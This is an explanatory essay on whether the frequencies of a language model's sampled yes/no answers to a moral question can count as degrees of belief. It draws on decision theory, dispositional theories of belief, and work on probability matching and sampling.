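# Whether a language model's answer frequencies are degrees of moral belief

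## What is a degree of belief, and why do a language model's answers vary?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, usually with some chance in each choice, so its answers to the same question can differ from run to run. Researchers who evaluate models often treat the share of runs that end in a given answer as a measure of the model's confidence in that answer. Philosophers call such a measure a *credence*, or degree of belief. It is a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means certainty that a claim is false and 1 means certainty that it is true. It is an open question whether these shares are credences. The question is harder to settle for moral claims, because there is no agreed list of correct answers to check the shares against.

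### Credences, moral and otherwise

Credences attach to propositions. A proposition is the content of a sentence and can be true or false, so "It is raining" and "Il pleut" express the same proposition in two languages. In *Precise Credences*, Titelbaum gives an example set in summer, when he has no courses to teach. He is more confident than not that he will go to his office tomorrow, so his credence in that proposition is above 0.5, but he doesn't believe outright that he will go or that he won't.

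The most widely accepted standard for rational credences is that they obey the rules of probability. Under these rules, a person's credence in X, written c(X), is never below 0, a logical truth gets 1, and c(X or Y) = c(X) + c(Y) when X and Y cannot both be true. It follows that c(not-X) = 1 − c(X), and that logically equivalent propositions get the same credence. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, a person who follows the rules has credence 1/100 that any given ticket wins, 99/100 that it loses, and 1 that some ticket wins. Someone can break these rules and still be more confident of some things than of others.

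A *moral credence* is a credence in a moral proposition. Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house, and on the way she meets a stranger whose car has broken down. She knows how much the friend is counting on her and what the stranger stands to lose, but she still cannot tell whether it would be wrong to stay with the stranger. If she leans towards "wrong" without being sure, her credence that staying is wrong might be 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines moral uncertainty as uncertainty of this kind, about basic moral principles rather than about the morally relevant facts.

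Doubt about facts can also produce the same number. Suppose another person is certain that breaking the promise is wrong if the stranger's need is trivial, and certain that it is not wrong if the need is serious. If this person is 70 per cent confident that the need is trivial, their credence that breaking the promise is wrong is 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7, even though they have no doubt about moral principle. Short questions to language models mostly leave out such details, so they leave room for both kinds of doubt.

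### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models work with *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network calculates a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The system then converts the logits into probabilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, with higher logits giving higher probabilities. It uses these probabilities to pick the next token at random. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes this step as a weighted lottery, in which a token with probability 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of being chosen. The system adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation. In the paper's example, the question "Who directed Fight Club?" might yield "David" on one pass and "Fincher"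 on the next. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens at each step.

A language model's probabilities come from two stages of training, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of words of text and code. The result is a *base model*, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and human rankings of its responses. So a probability of 0.7 for "Yes" begins as an estimate of how a text would continue, and post-training changes it for other purposes. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else, a mistake they call the redescription fallacy. By the same reasoning,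 the way answers are sampled neither shows nor rules out that something like a credence underlies the probabilities.

The person running the model may be able to adjust how it draws tokens. *Temperature* changes how far apart the tokens' probabilities are. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and close to 0 the model picks the top token almost every time. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and at very high values every token in the vocabulary has nearly the same chance. *Top-k* restricts the draw to the k most likely tokens, and *top-p* restricts it to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

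Many current models also write a *reasoning trace*, a text in which the model works through the question before it gives its final answer. For some of them this is no longer optional: Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, with thinking that is always on. The trace is itself a long series of draws, so chance enters well before the word "yes" or "no". Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, write the probability of an answer as a sum over all the traces that the model could produce, each weighted by its own probability:

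P(yes) = Σ P(trace) × P(yes, given that trace)

Very different processes can produce the same overall probability of "yes". Every reasoning trace might end in an even-handed passage after which the model answers "yes" with probability 0.7. Or 70 per cent of the traces might lead to a firm yes and the other 30 per cent to an equally firm no, with hardly any doubt in any single run. To distinguish such cases, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues stopped traces partway, sampled many continuations from that point and recorded the answers. They did this with sixteen models on mathematics and science questions, and found that the most frequent answer can change as the reasoning proceeds. In their opening illustration, it changes from 12 to 18.

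Practical verdicts vary in a similar way. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, asked a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, whether to invite a job candidate to an interview, and ran each prompt 100 times. The verdict varied on eight prompts, with an average of 46.3 per cent yes. They then restarted the model from individual sentences of its traces. Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified pushed the outcome strongly towards no. A run's verdict can thus depend on which consideration happens to come up. With a promise, the model might focus on the friend's trust in one run and on the stranger's trouble in another.

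### The promise question

A language model and its sampling settings together determine an *output policy*, the rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. Experimenters count runs to find an *answer frequency*, the share of independent runs of one prompt that end in a given answer.

Suppose an experimenter asks a model 100 times, "Is it wrong to break a promise to a friend in order to help a stranger?" Each run starts from the same prompt with no memory of the others, and the model must finish with yes or no. It answers yes 70 times and no 30 times. This count only estimates the model's underlying probability of answering yes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.78. More runs would narrow that range, but we would still need to interpret the probability, and there are three main ways to do so.

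On the *epistemic* reading, the split expresses uncertainty due to missing knowledge, which more evidence or reflection could reduce. On this reading, the model has a credence of about 0.7 that breaking the promise is wrong, and its answer frequency reflects that credence. Keeling and Street describe researchers reasoning this way about facts. If a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 runs, the researchers infer that it is around 95 per cent confident that he directed the film. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out that this inference equates two different things. A credence concerns what is true, while the variation between sampled answers is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from chance in the draw and would remain even if everything else were known. They call the assumption that the two match sampling faithfulness, and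 most of the literature on sampled answers makes it without stating it.

A *mixed strategy*, a term from game theory, is a policy of choosing among options at random with fixed probabilities. For example, a footballer may shoot left on seven penalties in ten so that goalkeepers cannot predict her, and this split need not reflect any uncertainty on her part. If the model's 70/30 split is a mixed strategy, the model has acquired a habit of varying its verdict. Post-training might have rewarded a spread of answers on contested questions, or the prompt might include an instruction to vary the answers. The number 0.7 then describes how the model answers, and the model could answer this way while being certain that the act is wrong, being certain that it is not, or having no opinion.

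The split may also be an *artefact of decoding*, a by-product of how the system turns scores into text. The network gives "yes" a somewhat higher score than "no" after this prompt, for whatever mix of reasons its training produced, and random sampling turns that difference into a 70/30 split. On this reading, no state of the model is a 0.7 degree of belief that breaking promises is wrong, and the model has no policy of varying its verdicts. Keeling and Street do not endorse this reading, but they leave room for it. They argue that, even with well-chosen settings, nobody has described a mechanism by which a model's credences, if it has any, would be reliably reflected in the frequencies of its answers.

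### What changes if the conditions change

*The wording.* If the frequency expresses a credence that obeys the probability rules, it should stay near 70 under a faithful paraphrase, because the proposition is the same. The question "Is it permissible?" should get about 30 yeses, since an act is permissible exactly when it is not wrong. A good argument for keeping promises should raise the number of yeses to the original question, and a good argument for helping strangers should lower it. If the frequency comes from a mixed strategy, it could also stay the same under paraphrase, provided that the strategy depends on the type of question and not on its exact words. But it should change when the prompt removes the reason to vary, for instance by asking for the one answer that the model would give to everybody. If the frequency is an artefact, it need not depend on the question's meaning. Reordering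 the options or substituting a synonym could then change it as much as an argument does, and the yeses to "wrong" and to "permissible" need not add up to 100.

To measure the effect of paraphrase, Matta and colleagues asked a reasoning model about 1,500 facts, using two phrasings for each and 16 runs per phrasing. The share of runs that gave the most common answer differed between the phrasings by 0.163 on average. Part of that gap must be chance, because for a question with a true 70/30 split, two batches of 16 runs would differ by about 0.13 on average even with the same wording. A test on the promise question would need many more runs to separate the effect of wording from chance.

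*The settings.* Frequencies can change with temperature on any of the readings. If the model answers in one word, with "yes" at 0.7 and "no" at 0.3, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the frequency of "yes" to about 84%, and a top-p threshold of 0.6 excludes "no". The readings differ on whether any setting shows the true figure. On the artefact reading, none does. On the epistemic reading, one setting should show the model's credence and others should distort it, because a credence would presumably sit in the model's weights, which the user's choice of temperature doesn't change. Keeling and Street propose a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and a top-p of 1, which excludes no token. A mixed strategy that the model learned under one setting should likewise appear undistorted under that setting.

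Experimenters can no longer try this on every model. Google ignores temperature, top-p and top-k settings in requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and plans for later generations of its models to reject requests that include them. Anthropic warns that such requests can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5. Researchers can still try it on models with public weights, which they run on their own machines.

*The stakes.* Raising the stakes is different from changing the case. If the stranger is bleeding instead of lost, the proposition has changed, and a lower credence that breaking the promise is wrong would be proper. A more informative test leaves the case alone and makes a mistaken verdict more serious, for example with a note that a hospital will write the answer into its rules. The note is no evidence about promises, so a credence of 0.7 should stay at 0.7, though the action that goes with it may change. The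 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines someone with 49 per cent credence that the members of some animal species have moral standing, who can gain a slight benefit for a human being by doing those animals massive harm. Going ahead because the other view is more likely seems reckless. On the epistemic reading, then, a model asked for advice might become more cautious as the stakes rise, while its answers to the plain question about wrongness keep their old proportions. A mixed strategy depends on the consequences of each option, so higher stakes could change the mixture or end it, leaving a single verdict in all 100 runs. If the split is an artefact, the note about the hospital's rules may still change the count, but a note of the same length about the hospital's car park could change it just as much.

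## What do dispositional and functionalist theories require of a degree of belief?

Philosophers have mostly explained credences by their effects, following Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". Ramsey held that the degree of a belief is a causal property of the belief, roughly the extent to which the believer is prepared to act on it. Someone who is almost certain that a frozen pond will bear their weight will walk across it to save five minutes, while someone with a credence of 0.7 will probably go round but might cross to rescue a child.

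Later theories differ over which kinds of action matter and whether action constitutes a credence or is only evidence of it. A count of yes and no answers would not be enough by itself to establish a degree of belief under any of these theories.

### Bets and preferences

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, used bets to measure the readiness to act. Suppose Sally is offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. She would buy it for 10 cents but not for 95. At some price in between, she is equally willing to buy the ticket or to sell it. If that price is 70 cents, her *betting quotient*, the price divided by the prize, is 0.7, and de Finetti took this number to be her credence in rain. At that price she expects to break even, because she stands to gain 30 cents with probability 0.7 and to lose 70 cents with probability 0.3, and 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 70 =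 0.

Money is a crude unit for this purpose, because Sally may dislike gambling or care little about a dollar. Ramsey worked instead with *utilities*, numbers that measure how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, sets out the reasoning. If U measures Sally's preferences and she follows expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, then

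U(ticket) = P(rain) × U($1) + P(no rain) × U($0)

As long as her two credences add up to 1, this rearranges to

P(rain) = (U(ticket) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0))

Her credence in rain is where the ticket's utility falls on the scale from getting nothing to getting the dollar. If nothing has utility 0, the dollar 10 and the ticket 7, her credence is 0.7. Elliott does not think this formula works as a definition, because real people violate expected utility theory even with simple bets. But he thinks it gets something basic right and explains why we can measure credences on a scale from 0 to 1.

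Leonard Savage, an American statistician, derived credences from preferences among acts. If Sally prefers winning a prize in the event of rain to winning the same prize in the event of a train strike, she is more confident of rain. In 1954 Savage listed conditions on a person's preferences and proved that anyone who meets all of them chooses as if maximising expected utility with exactly one set of credences. The conditions are demanding because they require preferences over every possible way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, however odd. Savage called the theory highly idealised, and he accepted that people who violate his conditions still have credences.

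In his 1974 essay "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis broadened the evidence to include facts about the whole person. He held that the correct credences and desires to ascribe to someone are those that best satisfy two principles. *Rationalisation* favours ascriptions that make the person's behaviour a sensible way to get what they want, given what they believe. *Charity* favours credences that fit the evidence the person has encountered, and desires that make sense for a creature of that kind with that history. Sally's credence of 0.7 in rain must therefore fit the forecast she read as well as the price she pays for the ticket.

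The betting approach is hard to apply to moral claims because a bookmaker can't settle whether it is wrong to break a promise to a friend to help a stranger, the way the next evening's weather settles Sally's bet. A bet could pay out on the verdict of an ethics panel, but it would then measure confidence about the panel. We could instead look at how much trouble a person will take to keep the promise, but that depends on how much she cares about acting wrongly as well as on how likely she thinks it is that breaking the promise is wrong. Someone with a credence of 0.9 who cares little about acting wrongly may take less trouble than someone with a credence of 0.5 who cares a great deal.

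### Is a credence a pattern of choice or the cause of one?

On a *behaviourist* reading, to have a credence of 0.7 is to choose, or be ready to choose, in a certain pattern. On a *mentalist* reading, the credence is a real mental state that causes the choices. If a system's outputs show the right pattern, a behaviourist can conclude that it has the credence, but a mentalist still has to ask what produces the pattern.

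Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, doubts that either Ramsey or de Finetti denied that credences are genuine mental states, although critics often read them that way. They may have thought of credences as real states and described them in a behaviourist-like way. Elliott argues that Ramsey was on the mentalist side, since he wrote of beliefs as causes of preferences and claimed to measure them only on the assumption that a certain psychological theory holds of the person. Ramsey later gave up the psychological reading of subjective probability in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript of 1929, and treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

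Functionalism is a mentalist view that keeps the link with behaviour. For a functionalist, a state is a pain because of its causal role. Injuries and burns tend to produce it, and it tends to produce groaning and avoidance. A credence of 0.7 in rain would be whatever state tends to arise from dark clouds and bad forecasts, weakens when the sky clears, and, together with a wish to stay dry, leads people to carry umbrellas. Schwitzgebel (2002) explains in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that a purely dispositional account considers only what a state would bring about. Functionalists also consider what causes the state.

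For the promise question, a functionalist would ask whether moral reasons raise and lower whatever produces the 70/30 split, and whether the same thing shapes the model's advice and the conclusions it draws. If the split appeared only in answers to this question and affected nothing else, it would not have the role of a credence.

### The monk who wants nothing

In 2007 Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek published the best-known objection to tying credences to preferences. They imagined a Zen monk who looks across a valley and believes that the mountain on the other side is Everest, not K2. The monk has credences, but he is indifferent among all things, so it is pointless to offer him bets. They concluded that if such a monk is even conceivable, no account that ties credences conceptually to preferences can be right. The betting formula fails for him because he values a dollar no more than nothing,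 so it yields zero divided by zero.

Some philosophers answer that the monk is inconceivable, because surely he would prefer an end to suffering to a kick in the shins. Elliott thinks this answer helps little, because on the usual decision theories even ordinary preferences can fit more than one set of credences. Theorists can rule out such cases only by adding strong and implausible assumptions about how many options a person has preferences over.

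Elliott himself concedes the case but argues that it refutes only the view that a person's preferences at a given time always fix that person's credences. He doubts that Ramsey, Savage or Lewis held this view. In expected utility theory, preferences come from credences and basic desires together, so the theory itself implies that two monks without those desires will show the same indifference even if their credences differ. A functionalist can add that the monks would still act differently if both came to want money. One might pay 70 cents for a $1 ticket on Everest and the other only 20. Lewis could also tell them apart by the evidence each has seen.

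This reply seems right, and it means that a language model with no preferences of its own could in principle have credences. But the monk is a convincing believer only because he has looked at the mountain, can reason about what follows, and would presumably be surprised to learn that it was K2. If none of this were true of him, nothing would make his credence 0.7 rather than 0.2.

### Could a credence be a belief about probability?

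Elliott assumes that the strength of a belief is not part of what the person believes. For example, his confident belief that he will never be a karaoke world champion is about his limited voice, not a probability. Other philosophers reject this assumption. Lennertz defends the view that every credence is a thought about *evidential probability*, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. If Amy has a credence of 0.5 that her parcel has arrived, she thinks it is 50 per cent probable that it has. This view could give a simple explanation of why credences ought to obey the probability rules, since someone who is 75 per cent confident of both a claim and its negation would have two contradictory thoughts.

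The main objection concerns evidence whose implications a person can't work out. Suppose a well-informed mathematician tells Amy that her parcel has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true, and Amy can't tell whether it is. She knows that her evidence settles whether the parcel has arrived, so she knows that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1. Yet a credence of about 0.5 seems reasonable. Lennertz replies that Amy can *accept* a middling probability, which means letting it guide her actions in this context without being committed to its truth. People may often be in Amy's position about morality, if enough careful reasoning from what they already know would show them which acts are wrong.

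Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, rejects the whole approach. Matching the evidential probabilities may be a standard that a rational person's credences should meet, but it isn't what "credence" means. We can understand someone who bets heavily on a claim and says they are confident of it, yet admits that the evidence is against it. Schwarz prefers to start from comparative confidence, which is being more confident of one thing than of another. Numbers between 0 and 1 only represent this relation. He adds that explaining it will eventually require dispositions to act.

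The dispute affects how strongly a model's own statements count as evidence of its degrees of belief. If a model answered "about 70 per cent likely to be wrong" in every run, then on Lennertz's view that would be direct evidence of the right kind of thought, provided that the model has thoughts at all. On Schwarz's view, it would be one more verbal habit to check against the model's advice and inferences.

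### Belief as a cluster of dispositions

Schwitzgebel offers an account of belief in general that gives preferences no special place. He holds that believing something is matching a *dispositional stereotype* well enough. A stereotype is a cluster of properties that we tend to associate with something. Tigers are stereotypically striped and four-legged, though a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. In a dispositional stereotype, the properties are dispositions. The stereotype for being hot-tempered includes reacting angrily to minor provocations and cooling off slowly after a fight, and being hot-tempered is nothing more than matching that stereotype well enough.

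His main example is Joe, who believes there is beer in his fridge. Some of the dispositions that go with this belief are behavioural. Joe will say there is beer if someone asks, and will go to the fridge when he wants one. Others are cognitive, such as a readiness to conclude that there is beer in the house. The rest are phenomenal, meaning that they are dispositions to have conscious experiences. Joe would feel surprised if he opened the door and found no beer. The woman from the promise example would have a similar cluster of dispositions if she believed that staying with the stranger was wrong. She would say so and would tend to drive on. If she stayed, she would infer that she owed her friend an apology and would feel uneasy.

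A missing response does not always count against a belief, because the dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Joe may be so stingy that he hides his beer from a thirsty guest, he may have blacked out, or his speaking might set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel calls such circumstances *excusing conditions*. If Joe denies having beer and is not lying, confused about the question, or under pressure, the failure has no excuse, and we would naturally conclude that he doesn't realise the beer is there. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule separates the two kinds of failure in general, but excused failures tend to stay within a narrow range of situations. The stingy Joe, for example, goes to the fridge once his guest has left.

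No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. Even a feeling of inward agreement with a sentence can mislead, since people sometimes agree with sentences they don't understand, and sometimes deceive themselves. Whether a person counts as believing something depends on how many of the relevant dispositions the person has and how central they are. In borderline cases, it can also depend on the purpose of the description. Schwitzgebel imagines a child who has read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but has no idea whether the Pilgrims were refugees or warriors. A teacher setting a quiz on dates might say that the child believes the Pilgrims landed there in 1620, while someone discussing the settlement of America might not.

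Answering yes to a direct question is thus one of the many dispositions that a belief involves. A model that called breaking the promise wrong in all 100 runs would fully have that disposition but could lack most of the others.

### Half believing and being half sure

Some people match only part of the stereotype for a belief. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly uses words like "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. She would withdraw the generalisation if such a word came to mind, but it usually doesn't. Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to a friend, but she sees through his excuses when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Schwitzgebel says that both women are *in between* believing and not believing, and that once we have described how each is disposed to act,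 think and feel, there is no further fact about what she believes.

He explicitly denies that these are cases of a credence of about 0.6, because Ellen and Geraldine are quite confident of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others. Someone with low confidence acts and reacts differently. If Joe were only 75 per cent sure about the beer, he would hesitate or qualify what he said, and he might refuse to commit himself if a mistake would have serious consequences. An empty fridge would surprise him less. He would tell the guest that he had better check, instead of offering a beer.

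The 70–30 split could come from runs that each leaned hesitantly towards "wrong", which would resemble the doubtful Joe, or from a mixture of firm yeses and firm noes, which would resemble Ellen and Geraldine. Ellen is probably the better comparison. In the hiring decisions that Macar and colleagues studied, a single consideration could change the verdict, much as a stray "anarquista" would change Ellen's answer. Schwitzgebel supposes that Ellen would settle on one view with enough reflection. If the split disappeared once the model considered both the friend's trust and the stranger's trouble in every run, we could say that the model would too.

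The comparison is imperfect because a listener could say when Ellen will agree with the generalisation and when she won't, whereas the model's 100 runs start from the same prompt and differ only in their random draws. The yes-or-no format also keeps the model from hedging in its final answer, and hedging is one of the main signs of partial confidence. In Schwitzgebel's terms, the instruction excuses the model from hedging, so we learn little from a bare "yes" about how firm the model's view is. An experimenter who wants to tell the two patterns apart should let the model qualify its answers.

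### A disposition's strength is not a belief's strength

Schwitzgebel allows for dispositions that are only likely to show themselves when their conditions hold, so a disposition can have a strength. If the model answers yes with probability 0.7, its disposition to answer yes has a strength of 0.7. But a disposition's strength can vary independently of the strength of a belief. A weighted coin can land heads seven times in ten without having any credence. If Joe is stingy, he might admit to having beer only three times in ten, even though he is always certain that he has it. A person with a credence of 0.7 that breaking the promise is wrong might say "probably" every time.

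With a credence of 0.7 in rain, Sally always buys the ticket that pays $1 if it rains when the price is 60 cents, and always turns it down when the price is 80. Her credence determines the price at which she stops buying, but here too it need not match how often she makes any choice. Frequencies might still reflect credences if minds answer questions by sampling from their own probabilities, as the philosopher Thomas Icard has proposed. But that is a further claim about how the mind works, and the idea of a disposition doesn't guarantee it.

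### What the theories imply for language models

*Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, a later paper by Schwitzgebel, extends his account to machines. He holds that what an entity believes depends on how it is disposed to act, think and feel, not on its internal architecture. Because it is so hard to tell whether an AI system has experiences, he also defines a substitute, "belief*", that leaves them out. A language model has this starred belief in a proposition if it consistently affirms the proposition when asked, often brings it up where relevant, rarely denies it or pleads ignorance of it, and usually draws the obvious consequences when they matter. These tendencies must also be fairly stable unless new evidence comes in.

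In early 2025 Schwitzgebel found that models often failed to meet these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes eggs to waffles, and sometimes would not choose. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, listed the elements in order, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Models were already very consistent about familiar facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Much newer models have since replaced these two, so the conditions will stay relevant longer than the results.

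A model that says no in 30 of 100 runs does not consistently affirm that breaking the promise is wrong, so it lacks the starred belief. That frequency doesn't give it a starred credence of 0.7. Schwitzgebel's conditions are for outright belief, and a version for credences would need to require steady signs of partial confidence instead of steady assertion. In the eggs and waffles example, he takes the changing answers as a sign that the model has no starred belief on the matter, and he doesn't infer a degree of confidence from them.

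Full belief, without the asterisk, is harder for a machine to reach. Schwitzgebel counts experiences such as surprise and doubt as part of the stereotype, because we want our descriptions of people's beliefs to capture their inner lives as well as their behaviour. A system with no experience could therefore be at best an in-between believer, however well it spoke and reasoned. But the missing experience would not lower its credence. If it had all the behavioural and cognitive dispositions of someone who is 90 per cent sure, it would be an imperfect case of being 90 per cent sure. Behaviourists do not require experience, and Schwitzgebel himself expects people to drop the asterisk in everyday talk about robots.

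Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, test language models against two other traditions. For *representationalists*, a belief is an internal state that represents the world and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think that models do have internal representations. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program could tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. For *interpretationists*, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its complex behaviour, whatever its internal workings. Both traditions require beliefs to guide action in some stable way, and Goldstein and Levinstein regard it as an open question whether those of language models do. Coding agents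 break a large task into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails, which seems to be evidence of beliefs and desires. But the user sets their goals, and each session starts with no memory of earlier ones.

Goldstein and Levinstein see instability as the most serious threat, because a small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behaviour. They suggest two replies, but neither helps us infer a credence from an answer frequency. The first is that every session creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. If so, the 100 runs of the promise question are 100 short-lived agents, of which perhaps 70 believe that breaking the promise is wrong and 30 believe that it isn't. The figure of 0.7 would then describe a population, and no agent in it need have a credence of 0.7. The second reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the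 user, and that what it says can differ from what it believes. This fits the promise question less well, since all 100 runs face the same user with the same words. If it is true, the model may hold one steady opinion about promises, but how often it answers yes would be a poor guide to that opinion.

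## Would someone 70 per cent confident say yes seven times in ten?

Suppose the woman on her way to help a friend move house has a credence of 0.7 that it would be wrong to stay with the stranger, and that she has to answer yes or no. If all she wants is to give the correct answer, she should say yes, and she should go on saying yes for as long as her credence stays the same. If she says yes with some probability q, her chance of being right, by her own lights, is

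0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

If someone is 70 per cent confident that the answer to a question is yes, and she says yes with probability q, then by her own estimate her chance of being right is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This rises with q and reaches its maximum of 0.7 when q is 1, so she is most likely to be right if she always says yes. Psychologists call this strategy *maximising*. If she used *probability matching*, giving each answer as often as she thinks it is true, she would say yes 70 per cent of the time and expect to be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time.

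A maximiser says yes in all 100 runs whether her credence is 0.51 or 0.99, so her answers show only that it is above one half. If she thinks one kind of mistake is worse than the other, her answers may not show even that. Suppose she is 70 per cent confident that an act is wrong, but thinks it three times as bad to condemn an innocent act as to excuse a wrong one. Saying yes then has an expected loss of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and saying no an expected loss of 1 × 0.7 = 0.7, so she says no every time.

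How likely a claim is and how to respond to it are thus separate matters. *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks* gives the example of a long-haired stranger who, given certain assumptions about hair, has a 0.727 probability of being a woman. Two people with that same credence can answer differently. Someone who maximises will always guess "woman", while someone who matches will guess "woman" about 73 per cent of the time.

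### Credences as sampling propensities

Matching looks less odd if minds hold probabilities in a form that produces it. Icard, in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, sets three conditions for something to count as a subjective probability, his term for a credence:

- (A) It captures how plausible the possibilities look from the agent's point of view.
- (B) It responds in some way to evidence.
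- (C) It combines with what the agent wants to guide her choices.

His definition doesn't rely on bets or preferences. Any psychological quantity qualifies if it behaves like a probability and meets the three conditions. He proposes the tendency of a person's internal model of the world to produce one outcome rather than another.

An internal model, in this sense, is a process that generates imagined instances of something. In Icard's example it generates rooms, each with some combination of a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink. The probability of a chair is the share of rooms the model would generate, in the long run, that have a chair. To find the probability of a chair in a room with a window and a lamp, the person keeps those two fixed and lets the rest vary.

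Icard shows how a small network could do this. It has one node for each object, and a positive or negative weight links every pair of nodes. At each step the network picks a node at random and turns it on with probability 1/(1 + e^−n), where n is the sum of the weights linking it to the nodes that are already on. With Icard's weights, a room with a window and a lamp has a chair 81 per cent of the time, and a room with a stove and a sink has one only 24 per cent. The five objects give 80 conditional probabilities, but the network stores only ten weights and none of the probabilities. Icard uses this to answer the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who objected that nobody could keep in mind a probability for every combination of circumstances.

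A person also needs a decision rule to turn imagined instances into an answer, and Icard describes two. Under Decision Rule A, which suits questions where only being correct matters, the person draws some number of samples from their model and reports the most frequent hypothesis, breaking ties at random. Under Decision Rule B, the person adds up how well each possible action would turn out across the samples and takes the action with the highest total.

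The propensities obey the rules of probability automatically because they are shares of the output of one process. A person's answers don't have to obey those rules, since she may build one model when asked "Is it wrong?" and a different one when asked "Is it permissible?" Her yeses to the two questions might then not add up to 100, even if each count reflected a real propensity.

### How many samples go into an answer?

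Suppose the woman's samples come out as "wrong" 70 per cent of the time. If she draws one and reports it, she says yes 70 per cent of the time, which is exact matching. If she draws three and follows the majority, she says yes with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. More samples bring her closer to maximising:

| Samples per answer | Share of yes answers | Expected share of correct answers |
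|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 61.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 63.5% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 66.9% |
| no limit | 100% | 70.0% |

Under Rule B the frequency also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly condemning an act is again three times as bad as wrongly excusing one, a woman who draws three samples says yes only when all three come out as "wrong". With her propensity still at 0.7, this happens 34.3 per cent of the time.

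Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, argue that stopping at one sample can be the best policy, because thinking takes time. Suppose someone has 100 seconds and earns $1 for each correct answer, with no penalty for mistakes. Giving an answer takes one second and drawing a sample takes a tenth of a second. If the likelier answer to each question has a 0.7 probability of being correct, blind guessing yields 100 answers and $50 on average. One sample per question yields about 91 answers and $53, and three samples about 77 answers and $47. The argument for maximising assumes that the person already knows which answer is likelier, and finding that out may take more time than it is worth.

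That excuse doesn't apply to a language model that answers in one word, because the model calculates the probabilities of both "yes" and "no" before the draw. Picking the likelier word would take no extra computation. The excuse fits better when the model writes a reasoning trace first, because no part of the system calculates each answer's total probability across all possible traces. Finding out which answer most traces lead to would take many runs.

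### What people do

In a typical matching experiment, people predict over hundreds of trials whether a ball will appear on the left or right of a screen. It appears on the left with a probability of, say, 0.7. People rarely maximise in such tasks, according to *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, and researchers usually describe them as matching. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* disputes that matching is the general rule in humans or other primates. It describes a middle course called over-matching, which means choosing the better option more often than it pays off, but not always, as someone who drew three or five samples would.

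The effect of difficulty is also unclear. Icard expects more matching when a task is complex and little is at stake, because people will then use fewer samples. But the participants in *Learning predictive statistics from temporal sequences* came closer to matching on the simplest sequences of symbols and shifted towards maximising on more complex ones.

These experiments concern frequencies that people have observed. To test whether a person samples from her own opinions, we would want to ask her the same question many times, but people remember their earlier answers and tend to repeat them. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess.

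Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues confirmed this in a preregistered replication, *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014). For 471 students who guessed again immediately, the mean squared error fell from 589 for the first guess to 541 for the average of the two. For 140 who guessed again three weeks later, it fell from 517 to 467. Vul and Pashler had found a larger gain after three weeks, perhaps because people had forgotten their first guess and so made a more independent second one. In the replication, averaging improved on the first guess by almost the same amount with and without the delay, although it improved on the second guess by more after the delay.

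This only weakly supports sampling. The instructions required the second guess to differ from the first, which caused some of the variation. Averaging would also help if each person had one fixed estimate and made random errors in reporting it.

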